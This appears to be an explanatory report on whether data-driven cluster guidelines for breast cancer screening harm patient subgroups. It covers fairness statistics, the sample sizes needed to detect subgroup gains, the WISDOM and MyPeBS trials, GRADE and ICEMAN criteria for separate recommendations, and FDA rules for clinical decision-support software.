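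Before calculating any gains, an evaluator has to choose the single guideline to compare the cluster guidelines with. For a hospital thinking of switching, this should be the one its doctors follow now, not a single decision tree like the one Alaa and colleagues used, because a weak comparison guideline makes any set of clusters look good.

The other is which errors to count. Suriyakumar and colleagues mostly use the overall error rate, which is nearly useless when a disease is rare. In cancer screening, each group has separate gains for missed cancers and false positives, and one can be positive while the other is negative. ConfidentCare's published averages amount to a gain of 1.18 points on false positives and a loss of 0.11 points on missed cancers. Alaa and colleagues give neither figure for individual clusters. The cluster that gets no tests has the largest possible gain on false positives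 and, if it contains any cancers, the largest possible loss on missed ones.

Envy can also depend on the type of error. Suppose a cluster's own guideline misses 10% of cancers and wrongly refers 4% of healthy women, while a neighbouring cluster's guideline would miss 6% and wrongly refer 9%. Among 1,000 women, 12 of them with cancer, the neighbour's guideline would find about half a cancer more and cause 49 more needless referrals, or roughly 100 for each extra cancer found. Whether the cluster would be better off with the neighbour's guideline depends on how many needless referrals are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

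### How a better average can leave a group worse off

It seems natural to assume that extra information can only help. Suriyakumar and colleagues use small invented examples to show why this is wrong. The simplest has 101 people:

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
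| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model doesn't use age or sex, so it makes the fewest errors by classifying everyone as healthy. The personalised model adds points for being young and points for being a woman. Suppose everyone starts at −1 and the model classifies people as ill if their total is above zero. It needs to add about 2 points for youth to classify the young men correctly, and about 2 for being a woman to classify the older women correctly. A young woman gets both and scores 3, the highest total of all, although no young woman is ill. Total errors fall by more than half, but all the remaining errors are among young women, whom the generic model had classified correctly.

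The model fails because it is too simple to represent "young or female, but not both". In another example, the model has a separate cut-off for each of three groups but weighs the evidence the same way for all of them. Two groups do better, but the third does worse because it needs different weights.

Cluster guidelines avoid this problem between clusters because each cluster has its own decision tree, but the patient groups inside a cluster still share one tree. If a low mammogram score is less reassuring for one of these groups than for the others, a tree that uses only test scores can't account for the difference.

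Designers can also harm a group when they choose between finished models by average performance. In an example with two groups, each candidate model can use only one of two features, and the generic model classifies everyone as ill. The last two rows below follow from Suriyakumar and colleagues' counts.

| | Generic model | Model using feature 1 | Model using feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in group A (60 people) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
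| Errors in group B (75 people) | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| All errors | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Ill people missed in A (of 40) | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Ill people missed in B (of 55) | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Designers who want the fewest errors will choose feature 1. Group B then has 15 fewer errors and group A has as many as before, although feature 2 would have halved them. (The paper's commentary names A as the group that benefits, but its table shows that it is B.)

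The choice looks much worse when missed illness is counted separately. The chosen model misses half of the ill people in group A, while the generic model misses none. The chosen model also avoids false alarms for the group's 20 healthy people, so group A's overall error rate stays the same even though its false negative rate rises by 50 percentage points.

### What happened on clinical data

Suriyakumar and colleagues' best-known result comes from records of 1,152 people, some of whom had sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They trained two logistic regression models, one with age and sex as inputs and one without.

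| Group | People | Error, generic model | Error, personalised model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | 11.3 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | −2.8 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | 1.2 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | 0.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | −2.6 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | 2.8 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | 1.0 |

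On the training data, the personalised model had a lower overall error rate than the generic model, but a higher one for women over 60 and men under 30. These increases amount to only about three extra errors among the 123 older women and one among the 49 young men. On held-out data, the personalised model's overall error rate was higher, at 34.2% compared with 33.2% for the generic model. No group's error rate fell, and the worst-off group's rose by 9.6 points. These held-out results are stronger evidence of harm than the table of training results that people usually cite.

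The researchers repeated the comparison on five other clinical datasets, mostly from intensive care. They report that at least one group had significantly higher error in 4 of the 6 datasets, although their results table appears to show this in 5. They used a lenient 10% level for significance. With 28 groups, about three would look harmed by chance even if personalisation made no difference to anyone, and two of the six datasets would probably contain at least one of them. The table lists 13 harmed groups, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

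They also trained a separate model for each group on that group's data alone, which is the closest of their methods to a cluster guideline. The gains in the table are percentage points of error on held-out data.

| Dataset | Patients | Overall gain | Best-off group | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 7.0 | 21.7 | −7.8 |
| Coronary artery disease | 181 | 2.6 | 10.6 | −8.4 |
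| Heart patients, eICU database | 1,341 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −8.6 |
| Heart patients, MIMIC database | 5,289 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 25,366 | 3.2 | 20.8 | −0.6 |
| Intensive care, grouped by HIV status and age | 7,797 | 0.4 | 3.5 | −23.3 |

Separate models brought much larger gains than adding age and sex to a shared model, and sometimes much larger losses. The two datasets with almost no harm are among the three largest. The third has the worst loss in the table, probably because some of its groups were small. A model trained on few patients fits their peculiarities, and a small cluster's decision tree can do the same. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no method that avoided harm on every dataset, and concluded that the most reliable way to avoid harm is to check for it.

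Their case study concerns 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury, about half of whom died. Adding sex and race to a model that predicted death lowered the error rate by 1.4 points overall but raised it for Black men and for men classed as "other". The groups' gains range from −5.2 to 6.8 points in the text but from −2.7 to 8.1 in the table. The conference version, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023), has the same mismatch.

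The effects are also uncertain because the test groups were small. The test set was a fifth of the patients, about 413 people, divided among six groups. If the groups were equal in size, a loss of 2.7 points in one group would amount to fewer than two patients.

In this study, Black women gained 3.5 points from personalisation, so the model met the no-harm condition for them. It was still wrong for 55.5% of them, which is worse than tossing a coin. The gain only measures the change from the generic model, which was even worse for this group. An evaluator therefore needs the error rates in the audit table as well as the gains.

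### How many patients a comparison needs

Applying both guidelines to the same women helps, because the comparison then depends only on the women on whom they disagree. Suppose the cluster guidelines miss 10 of the minority's 44 cancers and the single guideline misses 6. The difference is easiest to detect if all 6 are among the 10. The single guideline then catches 4 cancers that the cluster guidelines miss, and the cluster guidelines catch none that the single guideline misses. Even in this case, if the guidelines were equally good, all 4 would favour the single guideline one time in 16. The loss of 9 percentage points is alarming but could still be chance. McNemar's test, which Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend for comparing accuracy, is based on this reasoning.

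In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) asked whether anyone can show that every group gains from personalisation. They defined the benefit of personalisation as the smallest gain of any group, so a negative value means that at least one group is worse off.

The smallest estimated gain among the clusters is biased downwards. If four clusters all have a true gain of zero, each estimate is about as likely to be below zero as above it, so at least one of the four will be negative about 15 times in 16. An evaluator who reports only the worst-off cluster will then nearly always report harm where there is none.

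Monteiro Paes and colleagues then consider a test that has to distinguish between some group losing and every group gaining at least ε, a threshold chosen in advance. They measure the test by its probability of error, which is the average of its error rates in the two situations, so a coin toss scores 50%. They show that every test has at least a certain probability of error on some possible data. With 50,000 people and a threshold of 1 point, reliable testing is impossible if a model uses more than three yes-or-no characteristics (eight groups). With 19 such characteristics there are 524,288 groups, and data on all 8 billion people in the world would not be enough.

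Their rule of thumb is that each group should have more people than there are groups. This is of little use for a cluster guideline, since four clusters of five people would satisfy it.

Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tightened the limit and turned it into a minimum group size. For yes-or-no predictions and groups of equal size, each group needs at least

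m = log(4d(1 − 2v)² + 1) / log(1 + ε²)

people, where d is the number of groups and v is the highest probability of error the evaluator will accept. With four groups and v = 25%, the top line is log(4 × 4 × 0.25 + 1), or log 5, which is 1.609. For a gain of 5 points, the bottom line is log(1.0025), or 0.0025, so each group needs about 645 people. For a gain of 1 point, each needs about 16,100.

| Smallest gain to detect | People per group, 4 groups | People per group, 16 groups |
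|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 162 | 285 |
| 5 points | 645 | 1,135 |
| 1 point | 16,100 | 28,300 |
| 0.2 points | 402,000 | 708,000 |

Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of people needed. For false negative rates, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues' limits also cover, only people with the disease count towards this number. Four clusters with 645 cancers each would need 2,580 cancers in total, which would take about 215,000 women at the UK prevalence.

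With fewer people than these numbers, no test can guarantee an error probability of 25% or less on every possible dataset. With more, such a test may exist, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Even 25% is a lenient limit, since a coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time.

The formula also assumes the worst case, in which the two models disagree about every patient and exactly one of them is right each time. Screening guidelines agree far more often. If both miss about 5% of cancers, as ConfidentCare and the single tree did, they can disagree about at most 10% or so of the women with cancer. Cornelis and colleagues' general theorem accounts for this by replacing ε² in the formula with ε²/q, where q is the share of patients about whom the guidelines disagree. With q at 10%, the minimum falls from 645 cancers per cluster to 66 for a gain of 5 points, and from 16,100 to about 1,600 for a gain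 of 1 point.

Assuming the same 10% disagreement, an ordinary paired test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would need about 240 cancers in a single cluster to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 points. That is a more realistic target than 66. The minority in the audit table has 44 cancers across all four clusters, fewer than either number.

### An example from intensive care

Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care patients at one large American hospital. They predicted whether a patient would stay more than three days, with and without age band and race as inputs, and compared the errors for 13,337 test patients.

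| Group | Patients | Gain (points) | Change in number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | 0.63 | 53 fewer |
| White, 18 to 45 | 1,146 | 0.44 | 5 fewer |
| Non-white, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 | 8 more |
| Non-white, 18 to 45 | 696 | −2.16 | 15 more |
| Everyone | 13,337 | 0.26 | 35 fewer |

The personalised model was better on average and for both white groups, but worse for both non-white groups. The researchers wanted to detect a gain of 0.2 points. At that threshold, any test would be wrong at least 40% of the time in the worst case, close to the 50% expected from guessing. By the formula above, each group would need about 402,000 patients. The researchers concluded that a practitioner would probably keep the generic model.

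The loss among young non-white patients may still be real. The 15 extra errors could come from 25 patients on whom the models disagreed, with the generic model right about 20 and the personalised model right about 5. A split that lopsided would occur by chance only about one time in 500. The same 15 errors could also come from 115 disagreements split 65 to 50, which would happen by chance about one time in ten. Evaluators should therefore publish, for each group, how many patients only the generic model got right and how many only the personalised model got right. This takes no extra work and makes the gain much easier to interpret.

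A more detailed outcome can also help. When Cornelis and colleagues predicted the length of stay in days instead of a yes-or-no outcome, all four groups gained, and the non-white groups gained most. The minimum error probability for the test fell below 5%. A screening study might similarly be more informative if it measured how long each diagnosis was delayed instead of counting missed cancers, provided the delays are recorded equally well for every group.

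### Who has to prove what

Often an evaluator can neither show that a cluster guideline harms a group nor rule it out. The choice of guideline then depends on the test's starting assumption. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume that the group is no worse off and look for evidence of harm, so the personalised model stays if the evidence is too weak. (The inequality they print is reversed, so anyone who runs the test should follow their description instead.) Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and later Cornelis and colleagues, assume that at least one group does not gain and look for evidence that all do, so the generic model stays if the evidence is too weak. With the same 44 cancers, the first approach would keep the cluster guidelines and the second would keep the single guideline.

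The best argument for making the designers prove their case is that otherwise a guideline would pass more easily the fewer minority women there were in the data, because harm to them would be harder to show. The designers are also the people best placed to collect more data. Suriyakumar and colleagues take the same position on race, despite the way they set up their test. They advocate including race in a clinical model only "when there is evidence of gain".

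The best argument on the other side is that nobody has proved the single guideline safe for small groups either. Mammograms every three years miss nearly half the cancers in the densest breasts, and the US panel had no trial evidence about the right interval for Black women. If researchers have to show a gain in every group before a new guideline is adopted, the groups with the least data could keep a poor guideline indefinitely, and everyone else would have to wait too.

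Part of this conflict disappears if a screening programme decides cluster by cluster. A test of the smallest gain accepts or rejects the whole set of guidelines at once, but a programme can instead use a cluster's guideline where the evidence supports it and the single guideline everywhere else. Patients in large clusters then don't have to wait for evidence about small ones.

For the remaining groups, the evidence required should probably depend on what the new guideline changes, as should the choice between pooling and a cautious bound. If the guideline removes tests or spaces them further apart, its designers should have to show that the group is not harmed. If it adds a test, the programme can start on weaker evidence and monitor referrals.

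Showing that a group is "not harmed" requires setting a margin in advance, as in any equivalence test. Suppose a cluster has 200 cancers and the two guidelines disagree about 10 of them, 5 in each direction. The estimated gain is zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 3 points. This rules out a loss of more than about 3 points. Whether that is good enough is a value judgment, like the choice of the error limit.

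### Going back to the single guideline

When a group is worse off, Suriyakumar and colleagues' simplest remedy is to give it the generic model's predictions. This raises the group's gain from negative to zero and affects nobody else. In the kidney study, it would undo the losses of both groups of men. A screening programme can likewise return a harmed cluster to the single guideline with almost no extra effort, because its clinics already know that guideline.

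The researchers also suggest giving each group whichever works best for it: the generic model, the personalised model or a model trained only on that group. Black women in the kidney study stood to gain the most from this, 33.1 points according to the table and 37.3 according to the text. Returning them to the generic model would have made their results worse, since it was wrong about 59% of the time. Returning a group to the single guideline makes sense only if that guideline serves the group tolerably well.

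The evaluator then has to measure the chosen option's error rate on new patients, because the option will look better than it is on the patients used to choose it.

The remedy is harder to apply to a patient group inside a cluster. In the first cluster of the audit table, the cluster guideline misses 5 of the minority's 20 cancers and 11 of everyone else's 180. Suppose the single guideline would miss 10% in both groups, or 2 and 18. The programme then has three options:

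| Guideline used in the cluster | Minority cancers missed | Other cancers missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster guideline for everyone | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Single guideline for everyone | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Single guideline for the minority only | 2 | 11 | 13 |

Returning the whole cluster to the single guideline protects the minority but leads to more missed cancers in total. Returning only the minority leads to the fewest missed cancers, but clinics would then have to choose a woman's guideline by her ethnicity, based on evidence from three cancers. There may be a better solution if the designers can find out why the cluster guideline misses cancers in the minority. If the reason is breast density, for example, they can return all the women in the cluster with dense breasts to the single guideline, whatever their ethnicity, and then check the error rates again in new patients.

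## The trial evidence and panel criteria for separate recommendations

Hospital records don't prove that patients would be better off under a cluster guideline, because doctors treated the people in those records under the old guideline. This is true even if the cluster guideline misses fewer cancers than the single guideline in every cluster and patient group, and the result holds in records from another hospital.

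### What old records leave out

If the new guideline recommends mammograms for a cluster every year instead of every three years, the records contain no mammograms from the years in between, so nobody can count the cancers those mammograms would have found. If it stops mammograms for a cluster, the records show how many cancers mammograms found, but not what would have happened to those women if doctors had found the cancers later.

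A falling false negative rate can also mislead, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Suppose screening under the old guideline finds 80 of 100 dangerous cancers, and screening under a new one that adds MRI finds the same 80 plus 40 harmless ones. The false negative rate falls from 20% (20 of 100) to 14% (20 of 140), but the new guideline prevents no more deaths and exposes up to 40 women to needless treatment.

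*Risk-Based vs Annual Breast Cancer Screening* (Esserman, Fiscalini and colleagues, 2025) states that mammography brought more stage I diagnoses without a matching fall in later-stage disease. It also cites a trial of women with stage II or III cancer in which screening had found only 20% of the tumours.

A randomised trial avoids these problems by assigning similar groups of women to different guidelines and following the women over time. The consensus statement *Personalized early detection and prevention of breast cancer* cites European guidance that such trials should show whether a new screening programme reduces deaths from the cancer. It adds that experts have not settled how much evidence justifies changing an existing programme. Deaths take many years to accumulate, so the two largest trials of risk-based breast screening, WISDOM in the United States and MyPeBS in Europe, count later-stage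 cancers.

### WISDOM

Between 2016 and 2023, WISDOM randomly assigned 28,372 women aged 40 to 74 either to a mammogram every year or to a schedule based on their risk. For the risk-based group, the researchers combined the BCSC score with a test for harmful variants in nine genes and a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many common variants. They then placed each woman in one of four categories:

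| Risk category | Share of women | Schedule | Invasive cancers per 100,000 women a year | Biopsies per 100,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (five-year risk of 6% or more, or a high-risk gene variant) | 2% | Mammogram or MRI every six months, alternating | 1,279 | 6,647 |
| Elevated (very high risk for their age) | 8% | Mammogram every year | 428 | 3,207 |
| Average | 63% | Mammogram every two years | 233 | 1,173 |
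| Lowest (under 50, five-year risk below 1.3%) | 27% | None until age 50 or until risk reaches 1.3% | 169 | 981 |

The main safety outcome was cancer of stage IIB or higher. A stage IIB tumour is either over 5 cm, or 2 to 5 cm and has spread to nearby lymph nodes. The researchers wanted to show that risk-based screening would add no more than 50 of these cancers per 100,000 women a year. They also hoped it would reduce biopsies. Half the women were followed for at least 5.1 years.

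| | Risk-based | Annual |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14,212 | 14,160 |
| Late-stage cancers (IIB or higher) | 21 | 31 |
| All cancers, including non-invasive ones | 260 | 263 |
| Biopsies | 1,029 | 943 |
| Mammograms | 32,332 | 34,751 |
| MRI scans | 891 | 589 |

The late-stage rate was 30 per 100,000 women a year in the risk-based group and 48 in the annual group. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 40 fewer to 4 more, so risk-based screening met the safety target, which allowed up to 50 more. That margin was generous, since it would have allowed a rate about twice the annual group's, but the result would have met a much stricter one.

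Biopsies did not fall. The risk-based group had slightly more of them, though the difference could be due to chance. (One sentence in the article lists the two biopsy counts in reverse order, but the rates confirm the order above.)

The two groups' screening also differed less than planned. If everyone had followed their schedule, the annual group would have had more than twice as many mammograms as the risk-based group, but it had about 9% more. Women in the annual group had a recorded mammogram about once every two years on average, while many lower-risk women in the risk-based group had more than the researchers recommended. When two groups get similar care, a trial is more likely to conclude that one is no worse than the other. WISDOM is therefore good evidence that risk-based advice is about as safe as advice to screen annually, but weaker evidence about women who have a mammogram every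 year.

The trial also comes closest to testing ConfidentCare's no-test cluster, because 71% of the women in their 40s in its risk-based group were initially told to wait. Many of them had mammograms anyway, so the trial can't show what happens when such women go unscreened.

### What WISDOM can say about subgroups

Esserman and colleagues emphasise that nobody in the highest-risk category had a late-stage cancer. This is encouraging, but the category started with only 291 women. At the rate in the table, they would have had about 19 invasive cancers in five years. If 15% of those were late-stage, as in the annual group, we would expect about three late-stage cancers, and there would be none by chance about one time in 20.

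The trial also has no matching group for these women, because women in the annual group did not have the genetic tests needed to identify who would have been in the highest category. WISDOM therefore measured the gain from personalisation for all the women together, not for each category. Every participant had a BCSC score, so women with similar scores in the two groups could be compared, but the main article does not report this comparison.

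The trial also does not report late-stage cancers by ethnicity. Of the randomised women, 77% were White, 9% Hispanic, 6% Black (1,615 women) and 4% Asian. *WISDOM randomized trial comparing risk-based versus annual breast cancer screening* reports that Black women make up about 14% of American women in this age range. If the Black participants had late-stage cancers as often as the others, they had about three across both trial groups. At twice that rate, they had about six. Either number is too small for any analysis to show whether risk-based screening is safe for Black women.

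The share of Black participants rose from 1.7% in 2016–2019 to 11.5% in 2022, but women who joined late have had less time to develop a late-stage cancer. College graduates were also over-represented, at 77% compared with 47% nationally.

Laura Esserman, who led the trial, says in Fernandez's article that the findings "should transform clinical guidelines". The American College of Radiology, which issues one of those guidelines, has argued for keeping annual mammograms from age 40, according to *The limits of personalization in precision medicine*. Caution about longer intervals seems reasonable because WISDOM had few late-stage cancers and women followed their schedules loosely. The case for genetic testing is stronger. In *WISDOM Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), a separate analysis of the genetic results, 180 of the 605 women with a harmful variant (30%) reported neither a close relative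 with a relevant cancer nor Jewish ancestry, so many of them would not have qualified for testing under current guidelines.

### MyPeBS and how the trials formed their groups

MyPeBS randomised 53,143 women in Belgium, France, Israel, Italy, Spain and the UK between July 2019 and August 2023, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The organisers originally planned to recruit 85,000 women, as *Study protocol comparing the ethical, psychological and socio-economic impact* explains, but lowered the target to 56,000 because the pandemic slowed recruitment.

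*The current status of risk-stratified breast screening* describes the MyPeBS trial, in which women aged 40 to 70 follow either their country's usual schedule or a personal one with screening every one to four years. The trial's main aim is to show that the personal schedules do not increase cancers of stage II or higher by more than a set margin. The WISDOM researchers expect its results in early 2027. MyPeBS will be a useful complement to WISDOM because European programmes screen less often than the annual schedule that WISDOM used for comparison.

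A smaller Italian trial, TBST, divides women aged 44 to 50 by breast density alone. According to *Personalized breast cancer screening strategies*, women with dense breasts have a mammogram every year and the rest have one every two years.

None of these trials used a clustering algorithm. Experts chose the risk factors and thresholds, and in WISDOM and MyPeBS a statistical model determined which side of a threshold each woman fell on. In WISDOM, a working group met monthly to review the thresholds. From 2018, a board of clinicians and genetics specialists also reviewed women who were close to a threshold or had complicated family histories, and could recommend more frequent screening. Such a review is a sensible way to handle patients near a boundary, but it depends on a threshold that clinicians can understand, and the boundary between two clusters may depend on thirty features at once.

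The trials therefore test whether women with different predicted risks can safely have different schedules. They provide little evidence about clusters of women who have similar records but may not have similar risks.

### When panels write separate recommendations

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a method for rating the certainty of evidence and turning it into recommendations. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, explain how panels should treat subgroups. The default is one estimate of the effect for everyone. What a panel does beyond that depends on what earlier research suggests:

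- If there is no good reason to expect different effects, the panel keeps one estimate. World Health Organization panels did this for men and women with covid-19.
- If earlier research already gives confidence that effects differ, the panel treats the groups separately from the start. A panel on blood transfusion did this for children and adults.
- If a difference is plausible but uncertain, reviewers combine everyone, state in advance which group they expect to benefit more, and then test the prediction.

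Guyatt and colleagues advise testing no more than about three such predictions and discourage looking for subgroups after seeing the results. Clustering usually conflicts with this advice, because its purpose is to find groups nobody had thought of.

An easier way to justify separate recommendations, and probably the best one for a cluster guideline, is to show that the clusters differ in baseline risk. Treatments usually reduce a risk by about the same proportion in different groups, so people at higher risk gain more. Suppose screening prevents 20% of breast cancer deaths in every cluster. It would then save 2 of every 1,000 women in a cluster where 10 would otherwise die of the disease, and 0.4 in a cluster where 2 would. If 200 women per 1,000 have a false alarm in both clusters, there are 100 false alarms for each death prevented in the first cluster and 500 in the second. A panel could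 reasonably recommend screening only for the first, without any evidence that mammograms work differently there.

The designers would still have to show that each cluster's estimated cancer risk applies to new patients. This route also can't justify giving clusters different tests on the grounds that a test works better in one of them, because a claim about a difference in effect needs stronger evidence.

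### The ICEMAN questions

Effect modification means that an intervention works better or worse depending on some characteristic, such as age. Panels can judge claims of effect modification with the *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*. Its manual (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) sets out five core questions for randomised trials.

Two aspirin trials show why panels need criteria for making separate recommendations. An early trial found that aspirin prevented strokes in men but not in women, and for years many doctors withheld it from women. Later studies did not confirm the difference. In another large trial, aspirin seemed slightly harmful to patients born under Gemini or Libra.

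ICEMAN applies only to trials and meta-analyses of trials, so a panel can't use it to rate a cluster guideline based on hospital records alone. The table applies ICEMAN's questions to clusters designers found in a trial's own data and to clusters they fixed before a new trial began.

| ICEMAN question | Clusters found in the trial's data | Clusters frozen before a new trial |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No | Yes, if the protocol states the prediction and the results match |
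| Does earlier evidence support it? | Usually little or none | Perhaps some, from large observational studies |
| Does a statistical test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Sometimes | Only if the trial is very large |
| Did they test only a few characteristics, or allow for the number tested? | Usually not | Yes, if cluster membership is one of three or fewer |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs? | Usually not | Partly, because they fixed the boundaries in advance |

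Two definite failures normally limit a claim to "low" credibility, even if the other answers are good. Clusters found in the trial's own data usually fail at least the questions about prediction and the number of tests, so even a very small p-value doesn't normally raise their credibility above "low". The manual advises panels to use the overall result for every subgroup when credibility is "low" or "very low", and separate results when it is "moderate" or "high".

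The manual accepts combining many characteristics into a single measure, such as a risk score, to reduce the number of tests. A cluster label can offer the same advantage if the algorithm formed the clusters without using the trial's outcomes.

In a trial of tranexamic acid for injured patients, the drug cut deaths from bleeding by 32% when given within an hour of injury and seemed to raise them by 44% when given after three hours. The p-value for this difference was below 0.0001, but Schandelmaier and colleagues rated the difference as only moderately credible, noting that no earlier trial or cohort study had shown a similar pattern.

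The statistical test is the hardest question for frozen clusters. ICEMAN treats chance as an unlikely explanation only if the p-value for the difference between subgroups is 0.005 or less. If WISDOM's 52 late-stage cancers were split evenly between two clusters, and risk-based screening reduced them in only one, the ratio of the two effects would have to be about three to reach a p-value of 0.05 and nearly five to reach 0.005. With four clusters or unequal ones, the differences would have to be larger. A significant effect in one cluster but not in another isn't enough to show that the effects differ, because this can easily happen when the true effects are the same.

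### Whether a single guideline meets the same standard

Supporters of data-driven division can reply that a single guideline also treats subgroups unequally, for example through age limits, and that panels rarely test this. EMJ's *Cancer Risk Prediction Highlights Screening Inequalities* reports estimates of ten-year risk for all cancers combined among people in the UK Biobank study. Women in their 40s at the 90th percentile had a risk of 7.4%, compared with 6.8% for women in their 50s at the 60th percentile. A rule based only on age screens the older woman and makes the younger one wait, despite her higher risk. *Breast cancer guidelines ‘miss 95%’ of women under 50 at risk* (Storr, 2026) reports a study in which up to 95% of higher-risk women under 50 did not qualify for early screening under NHS criteria.

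Under GRADE's default, panels also need less evidence to make the same recommendation for everyone than to make separate ones. The covid-19 panels inferred that treatments work about equally well in men and women. If a panel used WISDOM to recommend one set of risk-based schedules for everyone, it would be assuming, from perhaps three to six late-stage cancers among Black women, that the schedules are as safe for them as for White women.

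The default is still sensible for most drugs, since real differences in proportional effects are rare and false ones have led doctors to withhold useful treatment. It is less convincing for screening tests. In the UK cohort, mammograms missed about twice the share of cancers in the densest breasts as in the fattiest, which is good reason to expect their benefits to differ. Panels should probably state whether a single recommendation rests on subgroup evidence or on an assumption.

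AI tools may help panels review subgroup results faster. *GUIDE* (Lin, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to find and grade studies and draft recommendations, while experts make the final decisions. On 12 sets of evidence about eye disease, the system's recommendations agreed with those of NICE 92% of the time. But a system like this can't make up for trials that enrolled too few people from a group.

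The designers of a cluster guideline could get some randomised evidence without running a new trial. WISDOM's participants filled in a questionnaire before randomisation, so researchers could use a frozen model to assign women in both groups to clusters. They could then write down which clusters they expect to benefit most and compare late-stage cancers between the two groups within each cluster. The model could use only features that WISDOM recorded for both groups, which rules out the genetic results. The WISDOM team plans to pool its data with MyPeBS, which would bring the total to more than 81,000 women. The cluster analysis would show whether the clusters respond differently to the schedules in those trials, but testing the clusters' own guidelines would still take a trial that assigned women to those guidelines.

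## How regulators review subgroup performance

A screening trial can take a decade, and hospitals can start using a cluster guideline long before the trial ends. A regulator could demand evidence about small clusters and patient groups sooner, but in the United States this depends on the guideline's form. Designers usually don't need permission to publish each cluster's rules as a printed flowchart. But software that assigns a woman to a cluster and recommends her tests may be a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates.

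### When the software is a medical device

In 2016 Congress took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency applies this exclusion. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows developers which products the FDA intends to regulate. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

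1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

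A system like ConfidentCare could pass the test on images if radiologists scored the mammograms and the software used only their scores. Software that analyses the mammograms itself is a device. Similarly, the software may use a BRCA1 result from the medical record, but software that analyses a file of a woman's gene variants is a device.

The relevance of the medical information must rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as textbooks and guidelines. Age, family history and breast density easily qualify, but clusters that one laboratory found in one hospital's records may not. In one FDA example, software that summarises a radiologist's findings becomes a device if it bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to such sources.

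Under its relaxed policy, the FDA will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance*, 2026). One of the FDA's examples is very close to a cluster guideline. In it, software sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a single recommended care pathway, which a clinician then reviews.

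The FDA gives examples of what is "clinically appropriate" but does not define the term. Suppose a cluster guideline recommends no mammograms for a 45-year-old woman. This contradicts the USPSTF's advice, so the designers could hardly argue that skipping mammograms is the only appropriate option. They could avoid the problem by having the software list both options for her doctor.

Two of the FDA's breast screening examples show what a doctor needs in order to review a software recommendation. In the first, software looks at a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status, and suggests that her doctor consider more frequent mammograms or an ultrasound. The FDA does not consider this software a device if the doctor can see the basis for the suggestion. In the second, software trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It counts as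 a device because its makers do not adequately disclose which information it uses, which variables influenced the recommendation, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity.

A doctor can easily follow a cluster guideline's short decision tree, but she can't check by eye whether a patient with thirty recorded features is closer to one cluster centre than to another. The designers would at least have to show the doctor which features put the patient in that cluster and how close the patient was to the next one.

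To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe their data by sex, ethnicity and other relevant subgroups, and identify groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. Disclosing subgroup results therefore helps software avoid FDA review. But the FDA does not check these results before the software reaches hospitals, and none of the four conditions sets a maximum false negative rate. A guideline that missed 45% of cancers in a minority group could in principle avoid FDA oversight if its makers disclosed the figure. The health secretary can bring a type of software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to cause serious harm.

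The exemption makes sense for software that does little more than a textbook. It is harder to defend for a cluster guideline that removes tests, because a doctor who sees a 45% miss rate in the documentation may not know what else to offer. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, but it is mainly concerned with urgent decisions, and screening is rarely urgent.

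The exemption covers only software for health professionals. An app that told women directly which cluster they were in and which tests to have would be a device.

### What the FDA asks for on subgroups

The most detailed advice on patient groups for software that is a device is in an FDA draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's B-list, below its top priorities for the year that ended in September 2026. MedTech Dive reports that Tarver, the head of the FDA's device centre, said a final version was planned. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the priorities for the new fiscal year. This suggests that the final version had not yet appeared, so the draft remains the best indication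 of what reviewers look for.

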